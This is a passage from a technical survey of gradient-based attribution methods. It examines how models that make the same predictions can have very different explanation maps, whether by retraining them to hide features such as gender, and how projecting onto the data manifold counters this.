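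Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, bring class differences to HiResCAM. This relative of Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its gradient position by position, without averaging the gradient first. If the network's last layer adds no constants, a class's HiResCAM heatmap sums to its logit. Setpal and Liu prove that one can add any heatmap $M$ to the heatmaps of all classes and still get the same probabilities from their sums. Their ContrastiveCAM subtracts one class's heatmap from another's, which removes $M$. If $T_{k,k'}$ is the sum of the difference map for classes $k$ and $k'$, then

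$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-T_{k,k'})},$$

so the difference maps determine the probability, whereas a single HiResCAM map determines only a logit.

Some examples come from a network whose training had pushed its heatmaps towards the object in the picture. In these examples, HiResCAM highlighted the object, but the network predicted the class that usually went with the background. ContrastiveCAM showed the background as the main source of the prediction. A user who trusted the HiResCAM map, which explains a single logit, would have concluded that the training had worked.

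The guarantee covers only an $M$ that is the same for every class. The probability depends only on the sum of each difference map, so two networks could have the same sums with their evidence in different positions, and ContrastiveCAM would produce different maps for the same prediction. Setpal and Liu also state that a position with zero in every difference map has no influence on the prediction. That is true of the features at that position in the last convolutional layer, but in a deep network those features depend on a wide area of the image.

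Setpal and Liu then trained networks with a loss that penalises background contributions in the difference maps. On Waterbirds, a dataset with two classes of bird, accuracy on birds in an unfamiliar habitat rose from 41.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy in the usual habitat fell from 98.7% to 94.4%. They note that HiResCAM and ContrastiveCAM coincide in this two-class setting, so the gain must come from the new loss and is little evidence about class differences. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, where there are many classes and the two methods differ, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8%.

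### The rival class sets the question

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". In the three-class example, $x_2$ counts against class 1 in a comparison with class 2 but makes no difference in a comparison with class 3. Both answers are correct, so a contrastive map is incomplete unless it names the class used for comparison. Similarly, beak colour may distinguish a gull from another species of gull, while wings distinguish it from a dog.

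With the probability or the log-odds, the choice of comparison is automatic and differs for each input, because the rival classes are weighted according to their probabilities. Subtracting the mean logit gives every class the same weight, however implausible it is for that picture. In the pixel-nudging test by Eriksson and colleagues, a contrast with the average of the other classes raised the logit instead of the probability, as the raw logit did. So an output can be shift-invariant and still be a poor guide to what would change the decision. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the averaged contrast and the raw logit gave extremely similar heatmaps for the bird classifier, which suggests that the part shared by all classes was small in that network.

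To debug language models, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, look for the first wrong token in a failed answer, choose as its rival a token that would have made the answer right, and explain the difference between the two logits. They use AttnLRP. A constant offset inverted AttnLRP's heatmaps for GPT-2, and taking the difference removes this kind of offset.

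In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "golden halls". Tan and colleagues compared the comma with the word "and". The instruction's word "commas" did not count against writing a comma in the small model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Maps of this kind were enough to show what had gone wrong in most of the usable failures in instruction following, coding and tool use. Many mathematical failures remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. Human annotators decided what counted as an explanation, and they often disagreed until they had discussed the categories.

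Finding a suitable rival was the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues required that the replacement token lead to a correct answer, and only 17% to 41% of the failures passed all their filters, depending on the benchmark. They also checked 12 cases by trying three other plausible rivals for each. The explanations changed only moderately, with an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most staying in the top ten.

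But choosing a sensible output to explain doesn't guarantee a good attribution method. In 60 cases where a model preferred the wrong token, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked input tokens until it no longer did. This took an average of 1.7 tokens when ranked by AttnLRP and 3.7 when ranked by a plain gradient. In the itinerary case, the plain gradient put most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

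### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

The results so far apply to models whose probabilities are exactly equal. If the probabilities may differ slightly, even the loss gradient can change greatly. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with their sine wave $\epsilon \sin(m x_k)$, which changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. A sine wave that depends on the sum of all the inputs changes every entry of the gradient by up to $m\epsilon$ at once.

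A real loss can't be negative, so it is easier to build an actual classifier by adding the wave to one logit. In the three-class example, we can add $0.001 \sin\big(3000\,(x_2 - 1)\big)$ to logit 1 only. The other logits don't shift by the same amount, so the probabilities change, but by at most 0.00025 at any input. At $(1, 1)$ the wave is zero and the probabilities are unchanged, but the wave's slope in $x_2$ is 3.

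| Output explained at (1, 1) | Without the wave | With the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of class 1 | (2, −0.731) | (2, 2.269) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | (0.670, −0.245) | (0.670, 0.760) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.445, −0.163) | (0.445, 0.505) |

The feature that counted against class 1 now counts most strongly for it. Comparing classes doesn't help, because the wave changes the difference between logits.

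For digital images, the wave doesn't need to be small. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which become 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1 after scaling. With $m = 2\pi \times 255$, about 1,602, $\sin(m x_k)$ is zero at every level. Two classifiers could then assign the same probabilities to every image such a file can hold, provided nobody resizes it first, while their log-odds gradients differed by $1602\,\epsilon$ in entry $k$, for any $\epsilon$.

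This objection isn't peculiar to neural networks. It applies to the derivative of any function that one knows only approximately or at separate points, and the usual answer is to assume that the function is smooth. Suppose that along any line, the slope of each model's log-odds can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and that the two models' log-odds never differ by more than $\epsilon$. The slope of their difference can then change by at most $2K$ per unit. If that slope is $s$ at some point, it takes a distance of at least $s/2K$ on either side to fall to zero, and over that stretch the difference must rise by at least $s^2/2K$. But it can't rise by more than $2\epsilon$, since it always lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Therefore

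$$s \le 2\sqrt{K\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $K = 10$, the slopes can differ by at most 0.2, which is too little to reverse the sign or the order of the log-odds entries 2 and −0.731. The limit $K$ would rule out the wave in the example, whose slope changes at a rate of up to $m^2\epsilon = 9{,}000$.

Many image classifiers don't strictly satisfy such a limit. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on. Applying SmoothGrad to the log-odds avoids this problem. If the log-odds of two models differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, averaging each model's gradients over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ keeps the two averages within about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$ of each other in each entry, however abruptly the models' slopes change. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$,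 this bound is 0.008. However, the resulting map describes a blurred version of the classifier.

Both limits assume that the models nearly agree on all the inputs around the image, including noisy ones unlike any photograph. Tests on real data can't establish this agreement. Two smooth models can give equal probabilities on the whole data manifold and still have different gradients in the directions that leave it.

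## The view that gradients mostly report directions the data never vary in

Anders and colleagues argue that training determines how a network's output changes along the data manifold but not how it changes in the normal directions. An image has many more normal directions than tangent ones, so on this view most of an input gradient is essentially random, and anyone who can retrain the network can replace that part with something else.

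The normal part of the gradient can provably be replaced, but whether it makes up most of the gradient in an ordinary network is an empirical question. Counting directions doesn't answer that question, because most of a gradient's length could lie along just a few directions.

### Retraining a classifier to change its maps

The experiments came before the theory. Besides the penalty that pushed heatmaps towards the picture's frame, Heo and colleagues tried one that lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest and another that moved the heatmap's centre of mass. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the frame penalty succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. The researchers chose the threshold for success.

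They also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, using composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine. After they trained VGG19 against LRP heatmaps, its heatmap for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine and vice versa in about 95% of the test pictures. The swap almost never succeeded in another network, DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what the networks relied on, which would make the new maps correct. They disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. For a manipulated DenseNet121, the original network's heatmap was still a good guide to the parts that mattered, and the new heatmap was a worse guide than a random order. This is fairly strong evidence that the new maps were wrong, although disturbed images are unlike real photographs.

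Most of these heatmaps show a late layer of the network rather than the pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about input gradients. In one test, however, the researchers targeted the plain input gradient of VGG19 and then looked at its SmoothGrad maps. Those maps looked convincingly wrong only after the network had lost about 10% of its top-five accuracy. The researchers concluded that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

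Their explanation was a sketch of two decision boundaries that separate the same points about equally well but run at different angles. Anders and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that requires the altered model to give the same output as the original at every point of the data manifold, which is stricter than requiring similar accuracy.

### The extension theorem

Let $S$ be the data manifold, a smooth surface of dimension $d$ in an input space of dimension $D$. Take any smooth function $f$ on $S$, and at each point of $S$ choose a vector $v$ perpendicular to the surface, with $v$ varying smoothly from point to point. By the theorem, there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole input space that equals $f$ on $S$ and whose gradient there is the sum of $v$ and the gradient of $f$ along the surface. Textbooks already contain proofs that a smooth extension of $f$ exists, and the theorem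 adds control over its gradient. Anders and colleagues suspect that differential geometers would find the result obvious.

The proof starts near a single point of $S$. There one can choose coordinates that flatten the surface, with $t_1, \dots, t_d$ for position along it and $h_1, \dots, h_{D-d}$ for height above it in each normal direction. All the heights are zero on $S$. Within this patch, define

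$$F_p(t, h) = f(t) + \sum_{k} v_k(t)\, h_k .$$

The heights $h_k$ are all zero on the surface, so the sum vanishes and $F_p = f$. The slope along $h_k$ is $v_k$, as required. The slope along $t_i$ is the slope of $f$ plus an extra term, $\sum_k h_k\, \partial v_k / \partial t_i$, which is zero on the surface.

A curved surface usually needs many such patches, and the formulas for neighbouring patches may disagree away from $S$. To join them, the proof uses a partition of unity, a set of smooth weights $\psi_p$ that are never negative. Each weight is zero outside its own patch, and together they add up to 1 on and near $S$. The finished function is $F = \sum_p \psi_p F_p$. It equals $f$ on $S$, because every patch does. By the product rule, its gradient is

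$$\nabla F = \sum_p \psi_p \nabla F_p + \sum_p F_p \nabla \psi_p .$$

On $S$ every $F_p$ equals $f$, so the second sum is $f\, \nabla \sum_p \psi_p$, which is zero because the weights add up to a constant. The first sum is a weighted average of gradients that all have the same tangent and normal parts. Farther from $S$, the weights can fade to zero.

For a small example, let the data lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, and let the model's output be the first coordinate, $x_1$. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. In polar coordinates the output on the circle is $\cos\theta$, and the height above the circle is $r - 1$. The function

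$$F = \cos\theta + 5\,(r - 1)$$

gives the same output on the circle. Polar coordinates break down at the centre, so $F$ also needs a smooth factor that is 1 near the circle and 0 near the centre, which is the role of the partition of unity.

At the point $(1, 0)$, the gradient of $F$ is $(5, 0)$. The original gradient there was normal to the circle, and replacing the 5 with −5 would reverse the sign of $F$'s gradient. At $(0, 1)$, the gradient of $F$ is $(1, 5)$. The original gradient there ran along the circle, so the 1 has to stay the same and only the 5 can be changed.

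The proof holds whichever output $f$ is, and each class can have a different $v$, so the gradients of shift-invariant outputs can be changed as freely as those of single logits. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable smooth function exists. It does not establish that a particular network can represent that function or that training can find it.

### How closely a target map can be matched

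The second theorem turns this freedom into a bound. Suppose an engineer wants the gradient of a model $g$ to look like some target map $h^t$, such as a picture of a number. Then there is a model $\tilde g$ that equals $g$ on the data manifold and satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big( \partial_i \tilde g(x) - h^t_i(x) \big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point of it. The proof first rescales the gradient and the target so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then uses the extension theorem to copy the target into the $D - d$ normal entries, where the error is zero. The $d$ tangent entries keep their old values, and each can be wrong by at most 1. The squared errors therefore sum to at most $d$, and their average is at most $d/D$.

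For FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues set $d$ to 30. The pictures have 784 pixels, so the bound on the mean squared error is 0.038 after rescaling. In the original units, the bound is $4C^2 d/D$, where $C$ is the largest entry that the gradient or the target may have. Saliency maps often have a few huge values, so $C$ can be far larger than a typical entry, which makes the bound loose. Even a mean squared error of 0.038 does not guarantee that a map resembles its target. If a target sets a tenth of the pixels to 0.5 and the rest to zero, its mean square is 0.025, so a blank map would also meet the bound.

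The bound also depends on the choice of coordinates. The proof assumes that the first $d$ entries of the gradient are the tangent ones, but the entries of a heatmap correspond to pixels. Rotating between these coordinates preserves the total squared error but not the limit of 0.5 on each entry.

Take an image of four pixels in which the data vary only by making all four brighter or darker together, so that $d/D$ is 0.25. Let the model's gradient be 0.5 at every pixel and the target −0.5 at every pixel. Both lie entirely along the data, so no allowed change brings them closer, and the mean squared error is 1, four times the supposed maximum. In pixel coordinates, the smallest error that one can achieve is

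$$\frac{1}{D} \big\lVert P\,(\nabla g - h^t) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ keeps only the tangent part. A target drawn without regard to the data will usually have only a small tangent part, roughly $d/D$ of its squared length. The model's own gradient may have a larger one, because the model has to change along the manifold to tell the classes apart.

In another respect, the bound understates how much an engineer can change a heatmap. The tangent part of the gradient is fixed, but the engineer can make the normal part arbitrarily large. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so a large enough normal part makes the tangent part too faint to see.

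Anders and colleagues prove the second theorem for plain gradients, Gradient times Input and one version of LRP, but they test Integrated Gradients only by experiment.

### A loan model that hides its use of gender

The loan example from the same paper does not depend on this geometry. The bank uses a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates heavily against women, which is clear from the gradient of the weighted sum.

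The bank now adds taxes paid as a third feature, at first with a weight of zero. With the flat 40% tax, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score. Adding 1,000 times this quantity changes the weights from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

The table shows both models for a woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2. A contribution is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, as in Gradient times Input.

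| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | |
| Original contributions | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Altered contributions | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

Both models give the woman a 0.30 probability of getting the loan and would give a man with the same finances 0.72. But gender accounts for 90% of the total absolute weight in the original model and only 0.06% in the altered one, so a bar chart of the altered weights seems to show a decision based on money. SmoothGrad would give the same misleading weights, because the score is linear. So the trouble Heo and colleagues had with SmoothGrad doesn't reflect a general obstacle.

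The weight on gender is still 0.9. The alteration has made it small relative to other weights but has not changed it, because applicants with the same income and taxes can differ in gender, so the data do vary in that direction. An auditor would find the discrimination by looking at the absolute size of the weight, or by changing the gender on an application and checking how the probability changes.

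To remove the weight altogether, the bank would need other features that determine gender. If every application also recorded a title, coded 1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Ms", the bank could move the whole 0.9 from gender to title. A weight on title would look suspicious, but a combination of many harmless-looking features that together determined gender would be harder to spot.

The two models agree only when the tax rule holds exactly. If the woman in the table had paid 0.199 instead of 0.2, the altered score would rise by 1, to 0.15, and her probability would exceed one half. With real tax records, a factor of 1,000 would produce erratic decisions that someone might notice. But the bank doesn't need a factor that large. With a factor of 10, the weights are $(0.9, 4.1, -10)$, gender's share falls to 6%, and the same discrepancy moves the score by only 0.01.

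Anders and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated applicants because the licences of two real credit datasets did not allow them to publish the results. In a related example, Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict income from real census data and found that LRP gave race and sex high importance. They then retrained the network so that the explanation no longer showed this, with essentially the same accuracy.

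### Image classifiers that display the number 42

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of real photographs, so for images Anders and colleagues had to approximate the altered model by training. They started from a working classifier $g$ and trained a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x} \lVert g(x) - \tilde g(x) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{x} \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x) - h^t \rVert^2$$

over the training images, where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the copy's attribution map. The first sum penalises differences in output, and the second penalises differences between the map and the target, a picture of the number 42. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs).

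The altered models' explanation maps showed a 42 even for test images that were not used in training. The similarity between map and target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered model produced misleading maps for plain gradients, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients. Anders and colleagues report that the alteration changed the probabilities by a mean squared difference of about 0.001 and accuracy by about 0.2%.

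Their detailed results differ between datasets. The table gives the range over models that they altered to fool different attribution methods.

| | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Mean squared change in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

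On the photographs, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points and the probabilities changed several times more than the summary suggests. These models are much closer to their originals than Heo and colleagues' models were, but unlike the models in the theorem, they don't match their originals exactly.

If the outputs match only approximately, the slopes could also have changed along the manifold, since a small, fast sine wave can run in those directions too. But when Anders and colleagues kept only the estimated tangent part of each map, the original and altered models' maps looked alike, which is some evidence that most of the change was in the normal directions.

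These results show what deliberate retraining can do, but the paper's evidence about ordinary networks is weaker. Keeping only the tangent part also made the maps less noisy, as one would expect if the normal part were mostly random. If training spread a gradient evenly over all directions, which is not guaranteed, the 30 tangent directions of FashionMNIST would hold about 4% of its squared length.

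### Forecasts and molecules

Two papers from 2026 construct the same kind of pair in other fields. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a forecast from two successive values of a series, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the second is always $\delta$ times the first. It compares the models

$$f_1 = \beta x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

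The bracket is zero for every series that can occur, so the two models' forecasts are identical. Their gradients are $(0, \beta)$ and $(-\gamma\delta,\ \beta + \gamma)$. This is the loan example with $\delta$ in place of the tax rate. In the paper's experiment, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored the importance of $x_1$ as zero in the first model and 0.25 in the second. Integrated Gradients and a time-series version of it gave zero and 0.20. A third model that really added a multiple of $x_1$ to the forecast got scores of 0.40 to 0.50, so the spurious scores were half as large as genuine ones.

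Methods that don't use gradients can have the same problem. KernelSHAP, which replaces some inputs with reference values and records how the output changes, also gave $x_1$ a score of 0.20 in the second model, because its replacements break the link between the two values. FIT and WinIT, which draw realistic replacements from a model of the data, correctly gave $x_1$ a score of zero in the second model, but they also gave it zero in the third, where it did matter.

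The paper treats zero as the correct score for $x_1$ in both of the matching models, on the rule that an input should score zero if it makes no difference once the other inputs are known. But $x_2$ also makes no difference once $x_1$ is known, so by this rule both inputs should score zero, even though the forecast changes whenever the series does. When one input determines another exactly, as with income and taxes, predictions on real data can't show which of them a model uses.

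In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built graph neural networks, in which atoms pass signals to one another along bonds, to detect chemical groups in molecules. They set all the weights by hand so that they knew which atoms each network should need. One network detects a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms of this group above all others in every molecule tested.

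The researchers then built a second network that gives the same answers for real molecules. It has five more layers, which pass the relevant signals along only if each atom has a neighbour that is also sending a signal. Every bonded atom in a real molecule has such a neighbour, so the condition makes no difference. But Integrated Gradients starts from an input of zeros and passes through molecules whose atoms are only partly present. The neighbours' signals vary along this path, and atoms outside the group receive some of the attribution. With this network, the ranking was perfect in only 7.6% of the molecules, although most of the errors were small.

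This case concerns gradients at impossible inputs along the path, not the gradient at the molecule itself. Matuszek and colleagues designed the second network to mislead Integrated Gradients, and they do not claim that trained networks commonly behave like it.

### Why discrete inputs leave the most freedom

The input format of these molecules makes such constructions particularly easy. Networks usually receive a category as a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the DNA letter A might be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and C $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Real inputs are then isolated points. An isolated point has no tangent directions, so $d$ is zero, and the extension theorem lets an engineer choose the entire gradient at every possible input.

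The function $x_k(1 - x_k)$ is zero when $x_k$ is 0 or 1, but its slope is 1 at 0 and −1 at 1. Adding $\sum_k c_k\, x_k (1 - x_k)$ to any output therefore changes no prediction for any DNA sequence, but it changes the $k$th entry of the gradient by $c_k$ or $-c_k$, and each $c_k$ can be any number.

For digital images, assuming that a model is smooth greatly limits how much its gradients can change without changing its predictions. The sine wave that is zero at all 256 colour levels can add 1 to a slope only if its own slope changes at a rate of about 1,600. For a one-hot input, the function above adds the same amount with a rate of only 2. Two quite smooth models can therefore agree on every one-hot encoded DNA sequence and still have very different gradients.

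In *Representable but Unlearned*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) study networks that predict the effect of small RNA molecules. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the network as it stands, and a dependence training-supported if the training computation constrains it. A correctly computed gradient is faithful but not necessarily training-supported. Their network had 8,192 parameters for connection types that never occurred in its training data.

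In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) studied gradients in networks that nobody had manipulated. They trained the networks to recognise patterns in DNA, using one-hot inputs with four numbers at each position. These numbers always add up to 1, so the inputs lie on a flat surface called a simplex, and raising all four numbers together leads off it. They measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. At zero degrees the gradient lies in the simplex, and at 90 degrees it is perpendicular to it.

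They found large angles in every model and dataset they examined, but concluded that the learned functions largely align with the simplex. One can test that conclusion by calculating how often a random direction in four dimensions would exceed the same angles.

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions in trained networks | Share for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
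| More than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The trained networks are not far from random, and at the largest angles some are worse than random. Most angles are small mainly because only one direction in four leads off the simplex. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to larger gradient components off the simplex, which is expected if training does little to correct those components. So for this kind of input, results from ordinary networks as well as manipulated ones support the view that the data leave part of the gradient random.

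One common method avoids the problem by changing one letter of a sequence to another and running the network again. This compares the network's outputs at two real inputs, without using its slope between them.

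## The reply that only the part of the gradient along the data counts

The data determine the tangent part of a gradient but not the normal part. Anders and colleagues therefore recommend tangent-space projection, which keeps the tangent part of an explanation and discards the rest as noise.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view for a different reason in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that a person can make sense of an attribution that points from one realistic picture towards another, but would struggle with one that points away from realistic pictures. They hypothesize that attributions are more structured and explanatory the more they lie along the manifold.

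### Models that agree on the data share the tangent part

Suppose that two models $f$ and $F$ have equal outputs at every point of the data manifold $S$. Choose a point $x$ on $S$ and a tangent direction $v$ there. Some smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ runs entirely within $S$, passes through $x$ at $t = 0$ and has velocity $v$ at that moment. The models agree all along the curve, so $f(\gamma(t)) = F(\gamma(t))$ for every $t$. Differentiating both sides at $t = 0$ gives

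$$\nabla f(x) \cdot v = \nabla F(x) \cdot v .$$

This holds for every tangent direction, so the two gradients have the same tangent part. That is, $P\,\nabla f(x) = P\,\nabla F(x)$, where $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space.

The models must agree on the output being explained. Two classifiers with equal probabilities on the data can have logits that differ by a common shift $g$, and their projected logit gradients then differ by $P\,\nabla g$. So even with projection, the explanation must use a shift-invariant output.

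In the loan example, the bank hides its use of gender behind huge weights on income and taxes that cancel for every real applicant. The only normal direction is $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, and projecting a weight vector $w$ means subtracting the right multiple of $n$:

$$P w = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\, n .$$

Here $n \cdot n$ is 1.16. The product $w \cdot n$ is 0.04 for the original weights $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and 1,160.04 for the altered weights $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. Both vectors project to $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$. Gender again makes up 88% of the total absolute weight, so a bar chart of the projected weights shows the discrimination in either model.

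### The split between income and taxes depends on the units

Neither model has the weights 0.086 and 0.034. The original model ignores taxes, but the projection gives them a positive weight. The data determine only that the score rises by $0.086 + 0.4 \times 0.034 = 0.1$ per unit of income when taxes rise with income. Projection divides this 0.1 between the two features according to which direction is perpendicular to the data, and that direction depends on the features' units.

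If the recorded taxes are always $k$ times income, the projected weights on income and taxes are

$$\frac{0.1}{1 + k^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1\,k}{1 + k^2}.$$

The table applies this to an applicant with an income of 0.5, whose taxes the bank could record in larger or smaller units. A contribution is again the feature's weight times its value.

| Taxes as recorded | Projected weight on income | Projected weight on taxes | Contribution of income | Contribution of taxes |
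|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.00006 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 0.04997 |

The contributions always add up to 0.05, but nearly all of that total can go to either feature. Without projection, changing a feature's units doesn't change its contribution, because if its values become a hundred times larger, its weight becomes a hundred times smaller. The weight on gender is 0.9 in every row, since gender varies independently of the other two features.

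One can avoid the problem by reporting only the joint effect, the 0.1, which is a directional derivative: the rate of change along one direction in which the data vary. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* suggests such derivatives for forecasting models, and requires that models which agree on the data get identical attributions. The projected gradient meets this requirement, but not the paper's rule that a redundant input should score zero. If a model forecasts $\beta x_2$ and $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$, the gradient $(0, \beta)$ projects to $(0.4\beta,\ 0.2\beta)$, so $x_1$ gets twice the score of $x_2$ even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

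Units are less of a problem for image classifiers, because all pixels share the same one. Multiplying every pixel by the same number doesn't change which directions are perpendicular, but scaling each pixel by its own spread in the training data would change this. The projection therefore depends on a convention even for images.

### Estimating the tangent directions

The loan data lie on a known plane, but for images researchers have to estimate the tangent directions. Anders and colleagues used two methods. For the small pictures of digits and clothing, they found an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface to them. They chose 30 by checking how well the surface could reproduce the images.

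Fitting a surface in this way requires neighbours that are slight variations of the image. In CIFAR10, the photographs closest to a given one in pixel values are not slight variations of it, so for this dataset they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short code and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. Slightly changing one entry of the code changes the decoded image in some direction. These directions are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives.

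For an ideal autoencoder, small changes to the code move the decoded image in exactly the tangent directions of the manifold. Ideal here means that the decoder $D$ only produces images on the manifold, and that $D(E(x)) = x$ for every image $x$ on it, where $E$ is the encoder. By the first condition, changing the code can't move the image off the manifold. Differentiating the second along a tangent direction $v$ gives $J_D J_E v = v$, where $J_D$ and $J_E$ are the Jacobians of $D$ and $E$, so changing the code along $J_E v$ moves the image along $v$.

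Real autoencoders reconstruct images imperfectly. Anders and colleagues used the directions in which the decoder's output changes most to estimate the tangent space, but they say they have no proof that these directions span it outside the ideal case. They trained a separate autoencoder for each class of CIFAR10, and the method took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They say the task takes a lot of computation and is challenging for larger datasets such as ImageNet.

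Small errors in the estimate can matter a lot if someone has made the normal part large. Suppose an auditor of the altered loan model believes the tax rate is 41% when it is 40%. Projecting the altered weights onto this slightly wrong plane gives $(0.9, -8.5, -3.5)$, and gender's share falls from 88% to 7%. The same mistake would hardly affect the original model's weights.

An attacker who knows about the projection can also target it directly. Anders and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST by training models to show the number 42 in their projected maps. The projected maps looked much less like the target than ordinary maps had in the earlier attack, and they remained more resistant when the researchers raised the weight of the attack term in the loss from 4 to 9. If the projection were exact and the outputs on the manifold stayed the same, no attack could change the projected gradient.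 Real attacks can change it somewhat because the outputs change slightly and the projection is only an estimate. The experiment tried only one kind of attack, so a better one might change the projected maps more.

The guarantee is weaker for Integrated Gradients, because most points on its path are off the manifold and have no tangent directions to project onto. Anders and colleagues applied the projection computed at the input to every point along the path, and found this more robust in practice.

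Projection also needs data that vary continuously. One-hot inputs have no tangent directions, so exact projection would remove the whole gradient. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that work on fitting attributions to the geometry of the data has used image datasets, not graphs.

### How much of a trained network's gradient lies along the data

To test their hypothesis, Bordt and colleagues measured how much of an attribution $E$ at an input $x$ lies in the tangent space:

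$$\frac{\lVert P E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}.$$

The value is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one at right angles to it. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the manifold has $k$, each dimension holds on average $1/d$ of a random vector's squared length. The tangent space therefore holds $k/d$ of it, which gives a random vector a value of about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

For the cleanest test, they made a dataset with a known manifold, MNIST32. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate new pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each from a code of ten numbers. A classifier trained on the original labels then labelled the new pictures. Here $k$ is 10 and $d$ is 1,024, so the random baseline is about 0.1. The other datasets were an enlarged version of MNIST32, handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR10, chest X-rays and photographs of retinas.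 For CIFAR10 and the medical images, they passed the pictures through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions as data.

They then compared the plain gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, all computed from the logit of the predicted class. On every dataset, all four had an average fraction above the random baseline, and the plain gradient had the lowest. Gradient times Input scored highest on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, while SmoothGrad scored highest on the letters and both medical datasets. They say both that all three alternatives improved on the gradient on every dataset and that SmoothGrad gave no improvement on MNIST32. When they repeated the whole MNIST32 experiment ten times, the order of the methods was the same in all but one run.

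The chest X-ray result is less secure than the others. Bordt and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.20, but the dimensions they report (7,168 for the manifold and 57,344 for the input) imply 0.35.

The fractions are easier to interpret after squaring, which turns them into approximate shares of an attribution's squared length.

| MNIST32 | Average fraction in tangent space | Approximate share of squared length |
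|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient of a standard network | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times Input, standard network | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient of a robust network | 0.68 | 46% |

So around nine tenths of a standard network's gradient lies in normal directions. At least for these digits, this supports Anders and colleagues' claim that the normal part makes up most of the gradient in an ordinary network. But the tangent part is about ten times larger than expected by chance, so training doesn't spread the gradient evenly over all directions.

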